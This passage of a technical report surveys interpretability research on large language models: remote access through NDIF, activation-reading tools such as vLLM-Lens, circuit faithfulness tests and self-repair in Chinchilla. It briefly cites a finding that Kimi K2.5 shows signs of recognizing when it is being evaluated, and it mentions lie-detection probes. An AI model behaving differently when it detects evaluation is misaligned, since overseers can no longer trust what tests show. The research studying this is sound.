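In December 2024, NDIF invited researchers to apply for free access to Llama 3.1 405B in return for testing the service. Prakash and colleagues later used NDIF to repeat their belief experiments on the 405B model, and Csordás and colleagues used it for their layer-skipping experiments on Llama 3.1. In July 2025, NDIF published a tutorial that reproduces the main results of the layer-skipping study, so that readers can rerun the interventions without access to a cluster. Outsiders can still only rarely check an experiment on a model of this size so easily.

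After its pilot, NDIF added DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in February 2025. In October 2025 it opened Workbench, a website where people can explore a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code. That autumn it also recruited testers for a feature that loads other models on request, and by April 2026 it was offering this for training checkpoints too. Researchers could use the feature to compare a base model with its post-trained version, a comparison the introspection experiments still lack for Llama 3.1 405B.

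In June 2026, NDIF listed four language models:

| Model | Status |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | hot |
| Llama 3.1 405B | warm |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | warm |

"Hot" presumably means that a model is already in GPU memory, and "warm" that the service has to load it first. The largest machine behind the service was a single server with eight H200 GPUs, which have 141 GB of memory each and 1,128 GB in total. The server cannot hold the 70B model at 16 bits per parameter together with both warm models, even if the warm models are stored at 8 bits.

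NDIF also counted more than 110 published papers that used the service or the NNsight library. Some of these papers may have studied only small models, since NNsight runs equally well on a small model on the researcher's own computer. The 2026 conference poster *NDIF* lists theory of mind, sentence processing and how models encode concepts across languages as topics of this research.

Access is free but not open to everyone. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the library is available worldwide, but the publicly funded hardware is for research and teaching by people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can install the same software on their own machines, but they then need enough memory to run the models.

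### Closed models

Remote execution could in principle work for proprietary models, because the user never receives the parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to offer it. NDIF hosts only open-weight models, so experiments on Claude's internals still depend on Anthropic.

Besides the cost, companies have reason to hesitate because users could work out a model's parameters from its activations. Many parts of a transformer multiply a vector by a fixed matrix, y = Wx. Someone who can save both x and y for enough different tokens can solve for W. If x has 8,192 entries, 8,192 tokens with linearly independent x vectors are enough, apart from rounding errors. A company that wanted to keep its parameters secret would have to restrict which activations users can save, or how many. It could return only summary results, such as a logit difference, and still allow many patching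 experiments.

### Searches for directions and full precision

Prakash and colleagues had access to the 405-billion-parameter model but left out the tests that patch only selected directions. Patching a whole vector takes one forward pass for the source and one for the patched run, while searching for directions takes repeated forward and backward passes for every layer tested.

NNsight supports gradients and training on the server, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include sample code that trains a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B. The obstacle to using these features is the amount of computation they need, which a shared service has to ration.

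Precision is another limit. Prakash and colleagues, *House of Cards* and the independent researcher who tested concept injection all ran Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits. Rounding the parameters changes every activation slightly, so these are, strictly speaking, experiments on a close copy of the model. The rounding matters little for a large effect, such as an answer that switches in nearly all of 80 cases, particularly since the source and destination runs use the same rounded parameters. It matters more for small effects and null results. Running the same experiment on Llama 3.1 70B at both 8 and 16 bits would test the effect of rounding with fairly little compute.

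NDIF's server with H200 GPUs has enough memory to hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision, which takes 810 GB, but the June 2026 model list does not include the model's precision.

### Reading activations from a trillion-parameter model

Companies that offer chatbots run their models on inference engines, programs such as vLLM and SGLang that keep the GPUs as busy as possible. These engines are much faster than the software that most interpretability research uses, but the techniques that make them fast also make research harder. They join tokens from different users' prompts into one long batch and cut long prompts into chunks, so an activation arrives without any indication of which text it belongs to.

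Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company modified SGLang to save activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The modified engine copies the residual stream after one layer to a spare area of GPU memory and continues the forward pass. Other processes move the copy to disk and match it to the text and token it came from.

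Goodfire used this system to collect activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of the English Wikipedia, in one night. The activations take up 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token. A server with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such servers would need about six hours.

Goodfire needed this much data to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Many of these directions correspond to recognizable concepts, but finding out whether Kimi K2 Thinking uses them requires an intervention.

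The speed is also due to Goodfire only reading existing text. A transformer can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time, so interventions during generation are much slower per token.

### Changing activations in fast engines

Goodfire extended the same system to change activations. This operation, called steering, adds a direction from the autoencoder to the model's activations. The system can strengthen or weaken the direction while the model is writing out its reasoning. The post shows examples but doesn't measure how often steering has the intended effect, so it demonstrates that interventions on a trillion-parameter model are technically possible but doesn't establish anything about the model's mechanisms.

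*vLLM-Lens*, a plugin released through the UK government's GitHub account, lets anyone with the hardware perform similar operations. It can read the residual stream and add vectors to it. When a model is split among GPUs, the GPUs that share a layer all hold the same residual stream after that layer. The plugin therefore needs to read only one copy, but it has to add a steering vector to every copy to keep them identical.

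Its developers tested it by running three lie-detection probes on 371 dialogues. This took just under two minutes for Gemma 3 27B on two GPUs, and about four and a half minutes for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on 16 H100 GPUs. Sixteen 80 GB GPUs hold 1,280 GB, so Kimi K2.5 must have run at fewer than 16 bits per parameter.

In a test of reading speed on OPT 30B, vLLM-Lens was 8 times as fast as ordinary hooks and nearly 11 times as fast as the version of NNsight for vLLM available at the time. The vLLM-Lens developers expected the difference from NNsight to be temporary. In a provisional test, an unreleased version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. The developers had also tuned vLLM-Lens on the computers they used for the test.

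NNsight began supporting vLLM in early 2025. A December 2025 update made interventions possible on models split among several GPUs (NDIF, *Releases*, 2026). NNsight's vLLM support is more flexible than vLLM-Lens, which works only on the residual stream.

That restriction decides which of the experiments in this report a researcher could repeat on a trillion-parameter model. Adding a vector is all that concept injection and function vectors require, once someone has the vector. Patching the residual stream is possible too, at least in principle, since adding the difference between the source and destination activations at one token has the same effect as replacing one with the other:

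h_destination + (h_source − h_destination) = h_source

vLLM-Lens can apply different vectors to different prompts in the same batch, so a sweep over layers could run many patches at once. The filter-head experiments are out of reach without further programming, because they replace the queries of single attention heads, and so is the path patching that Lieberum and colleagues used on Chinchilla.

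Access to the largest models sometimes changes what researchers can find. *vLLM-Lens* cites 2026 work by Read and colleagues, who found signs that Kimi K2.5 recognizes when someone is evaluating it, but found no such signs in smaller models. Researchers could not have tested what causes this with a method that works only on small models.

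## How complete the explanations are beside those of small models

Researchers often judge methods for finding circuits against one example from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they call indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average logit difference is 3.56.

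### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit has 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues sorted into seven groups. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first "John" or to the token after it. They record that the name occurs twice and where it first stood.
2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) copy this information into the queries of later heads. This lowers those heads' attention to both mentions of John.
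3. The later heads, called name movers, therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Chinchilla's content gatherers similarly steer the attention of the correct letter heads. The GPT-2 circuit also has negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over if the name movers stop working. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

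They tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of heads with their averages over sentences that contain three different names. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the repeated name.

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit perform as well as the whole model when all other heads are ablated? | It keeps 87% of the logit difference |
| Completeness | Do the circuit and the model still perform alike when both lose the same heads? | Yes for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but not for sets chosen to expose a gap |
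| Minimality | Does each head matter, at least after the removal of certain others? | Yes, but some contribute only about 1% |

The completeness test is there to catch redundancy. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that each do the whole task. Either one alone would pass the faithfulness test, though it would explain only half of the mechanism. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the model and K a set of heads removed from both, the test measures

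gap(K) = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

A greedy search, which adds heads to K one at a time to widen the gap, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is also 87% of the original logit difference. A high figure is bad here because it means the model could still do much of the task without those heads, while the circuit could not.

A smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But the smaller circuit did worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

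The explanation led the researchers to predict correctly that a second mention of Mary would cause more errors, because the circuit detects the repeated name. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. But the explanation leaves out the MLPs, which the researchers did not ablate when they tested the circuit. GPT-2 small could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

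### Why the 87% depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the faithfulness of the same circuit in other reasonable ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between parts instead of whole parts | Higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
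| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only outside the circuit's positions | Lower |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does. Some combinations of choices also gave scores below 0%, where the circuit favours the wrong name.

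An example with invented figures shows the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The circuit scores 100% when the averages are compared, because they are equal. But its percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. The real circuit also matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and its scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

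Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Averaging over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so a circuit that passes this test must also contain the parts that supply it.

Even in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which parts belong to the circuit can depend on how the connections are tested. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Zeroing it breaks the model, but replacing its values with those from another prompt changes nothing, so one can defensibly include the connection in the circuit or leave it out. The small-model standard is therefore a well-tested explanation of one narrow task, and its 87% figure is not a fixed benchmark for large-model studies.

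### The same circuit in larger Pythia models

If circuits stayed the same as models grew, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a large one. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether circuits stay the same in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They looked for circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks, including indirect object identification.

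The algorithm for that task was largely the same in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and it remained stable once it had formed, but the roles of individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and lost this role at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. The circuit also differed slightly between sizes, with heads that detect a repeated name directly being part of it in the larger models but not in the 160-million-parameter one.

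Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of parts in its circuit was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. So a researcher who finds the same algorithm in a larger model may still have more parts to identify.

These results don't extend to models of 70 billion parameters, 25 times the size of the largest in which Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits. They left out the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models because of the computation required. They also chose tasks that small models can do, and they note that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. All the models came from one family and were trained on the same data. The circuits had to reproduce only 80% of the model's performance, and the researchers did not run the completeness test, which they say is seldom used because it is complex and takes a lot of computation.

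### The large-model cases side by side

The table sets the main results at 70 billion parameters and above beside the GPT-2 circuit.

| Behaviour and model | Parts found | Share of the model | Behaviour recovered or lost | What stayed unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small (for comparison) | 26 heads | 18% of heads | Circuit alone keeps 87% of the logit difference | MLPs; gaps found by the greedy search |
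| Multiple choice, Chinchilla 70B | 32 heads, 13 MLPs | 0.9% of heads and MLPs | Patching them recovers most of the accuracy | How the model finds the right answer; unfamiliar labels |
| Characters' beliefs, Llama 3 70B | Vectors at certain tokens and layers | Not measured | Patches switch the answer as predicted | Which heads move the information; how one character's view of another enters |
| Selecting from a list, Llama 3.3 70B | 79 heads | 1.5% of heads | Patching redirects 86% of answers; removal leaves 22.5% accuracy | Most of the route used when the question comes first; counting |
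| Tasks from examples, Llama 2 70B | 100 heads | 2% of heads | Adding their output raises accuracy from 8% to 84% | How later layers carry out the task; translation |
| Abstract rules, Llama 3.1 70B | Three kinds of head | No fixed number | Removal takes the right answer's probability to zero | Whether the heads carry a variable or a position |
| Two-step questions, Llama 3 70B | No specific parts | Not measured | Back-patching corrects up to 58% of failures | Why the second step fails |
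| Writing in French, Llama 2 70B | About 5,000 to 6,200 neurons | 0.2–0.3% of neurons | Removal cuts the score from 4.2 to 2.5 out of 10 | What each neuron computes |
| General performance, DeepSeek-R1 | 10 experts | 0.06% of experts | Removal cuts the average score from 76% to 2% | Which computations fail, and in what order |

The large-model explanations look more precise than they are because they involve a small share of each model's components. That share depends on what the researchers count. Wang and colleagues' circuit, for example, makes up only 1.1% of GPT-2 small if each head counts separately at each token position. A share can also be small because the study covered only one step of the behaviour.

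The recovery figures come from different tests. The GPT-2 test disables the attention heads outside the circuit, so the circuit has to perform the task without them. None of the large-model results in the table comes from such a test. When researchers patch 45 parts of Chinchilla or 79 heads of Llama, every other part keeps running and can supply whatever the patched ones lack. In this respect, the large-model explanations are less complete.

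Some studies of large models, such as the filter-head study and Lieberum and colleagues' work on correct letter heads, explain more about what the heads' queries encode than the GPT-2 study does. In that study, Wang and colleagues identified what information the S-inhibition heads pass on, but could not explain why those heads attend where they do.

### Compensation by later parts

One reason an explanation can look partial is self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues measured in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one whole layer of attention heads at a time. They then added up how the direct effects of later layers changed:

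compensation = Σ (direct effect after the removal − direct effect before it)

In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss in the answer's logit. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

The compensation has two sources. After the removal of one attention layer, another attention layer further on often contributes more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lower it less. A simple model shows why the difference matters. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the part under study, which normally has the value u, and f is a later part:

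- Erasure: f = −x, so y is always 0.
- Self-repair: f = 0 while x works and f = u when someone removes x, so y is always u.

Removing x leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair, so the total effect is zero in either case. With erasure, x never influenced the output, whereas with self-repair it produced the whole output until it was removed. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at how later parts of the model respond. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of compensation that came from MLPs rather than attention layers grew with depth. At layer 23, where the compensation was most predictable, nearly all of it came from MLPs.

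Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model. Google DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

The Hydra effect would help explain why direct and total effects agree only loosely in Chinchilla 70B. But McGrath and colleagues measured whole layers in a model a tenth of the size, so their 70% figure can't be used to correct the scores of individual heads in the larger model.

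Later layers also oppose earlier ones in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the two contributions was about −0.2, which means the second cancels about a fifth of the first if both have the same length. When the researchers scaled up one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's correction grew roughly in proportion.

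GPT-2, the source of the best-known small-model circuit, does not show this pattern. Csordás and colleagues found a related one in Llama 3.1 70B, where many layers in the first half partly cancel what the residual stream already contains. In such a model, a component with a large direct effect may be writing something that the next layer removes.

### Interactions that single patches miss

A sweep that patches one part at a time can also rank the wrong parts highest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed this on the GPT-2 circuit, using exact patching. The name mover L9 H9 had a denoising effect of 2.58, the highest of all 144 heads. Its noising effect was only 0.29, which ranked twelfth, because the rest of the intact model made up for nearly all of the loss. Four backup name movers ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

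Denoising misses different parts of the circuit. Nine heads in the circuit help to detect the repeated name. All nine were in the top 26 under noising, but only one was under denoising. Restoring one of these heads does little in a sentence with three different names, because there is no repetition to detect.

Scores for single heads also fail to predict the effect of removing many at once. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is removed, so a single importance score for them would be misleading.

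There is some evidence of the same problem at 70 billion parameters. The joint search for filter heads, which accounts for some interactions, found a more effective set than patching heads one at a time. Lieberum and colleagues selected the 45 parts in Chinchilla by their separate effects, so that selection is more vulnerable to the problem.

Testing every interaction is infeasible, even in small models. Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLPs form 13.5 million pairs. At ten passes a second, patching every pair would take about 16 days for a single pair of prompts, and would still miss interactions among three or more parts.

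### Where cost cuts a study short

Some of the gaps in the table exist because finer sweeps take more compute. The Chinchilla study mainly covers the end of its circuit, and the belief study does not go down to individual attention heads.

The compute required is a weaker reason for omitting faithfulness tests. Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit takes one extra pass per prompt, however many parts the model has. A greedy search for gaps would also be feasible. With 45 parts, trying every remaining part at each step takes at most 1,035 trials. Each trial needs a run of the reduced circuit and one of the reduced model, so 128 prompts would take about 265,000 passes, or a little over seven hours at ten passes a second.

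Most of the large-model studies don't propose a circuit from input to output, which is the harder problem. If researchers ablated everything in Chinchilla except the 45 parts, the model would almost certainly fail, because the list leaves out the parts that process the question. This test becomes useful only after someone has traced the earlier steps, and the compute needed for exact patching matters when tracing them.

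### Whether size causes the mess

GPT-2 small and 70-billion-parameter models differ in more than size. The large models are newer, were trained on different data and perform different tasks, and researchers tested them in different ways. Studies that applied the same test to models of several sizes are a better guide to the effect of size.

| Test | Model sizes (parameters) | Result as size grows |
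|---|---|---|
| Lookbacks for beliefs | 14, 70 and 405 billion | Same sequence of steps |
| Filter heads | 8, 9, 27 and 70 billion | Similar for types of object; best for nationalities and landmarks at 70 billion |
| Heads for abstract rules | 2 to 72 billion | All three kinds at every size |
| Function vectors | 1.5 to 72 billion | No clear trend |
| Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Same pattern |
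| Second step of two-fact questions | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Equally weak evidence at each size |

In these comparisons, the explanations do not get messier as models grow from a few billion to 405 billion parameters. The 38-head circuit for swapped boxes in Gemma 2 9B also shows that more complete tests are possible in models much larger than GPT-2. So the lack of such a result at 70 billion parameters may have more to do with what researchers have tried than with what is possible at that size.

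Most of the evidence that size matters comes from much smaller models. In Pythia, larger models had circuits with more parts. Wang and colleagues' preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, found that some of the heads that write the answer attend to neither name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how noising and denoising rank the heads on the indirect-object task. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The value for GPT-2 medium was the lowest on this task, below even that of the larger GPT-2 XL, so the disagreement does not simply increase with size.

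Task and method seem to explain more of the difference in completeness than model size does. Indirect object identification uses 15 sentence templates and two possible answers, while a multiple-choice question can draw on any subject. Running Wang and colleagues' three tests on the indirect-object task in Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B would separate the effect of size from that of the task.

### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

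In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model of undisclosed size. They replaced its MLPs with a substitute network made of features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to recognizable concepts. For a single prompt, they then graphed how the active features influence one another and the answer. They tested the main links by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

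The researchers estimate that these graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The table of large-model cases has no comparable figure because each row is a behaviour chosen for study. The researchers also think that even their successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes, so the figure of a quarter does not measure how complete the explanations are.

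The graphs keep each head's attention fixed at its value in the original run, so they do not explain why a head attends to one token and not another. The patching studies on Chinchilla and Llama are strongest on this point. Circuit tracing can follow a computation through the MLPs, which most of those studies treat as single units or leave out. The substitute network can also write to several later layers at once. Patrawala and colleagues argue that this helps in models whose neighbouring layers correct each other, because a feature found in one layer's output may be gone after the next.
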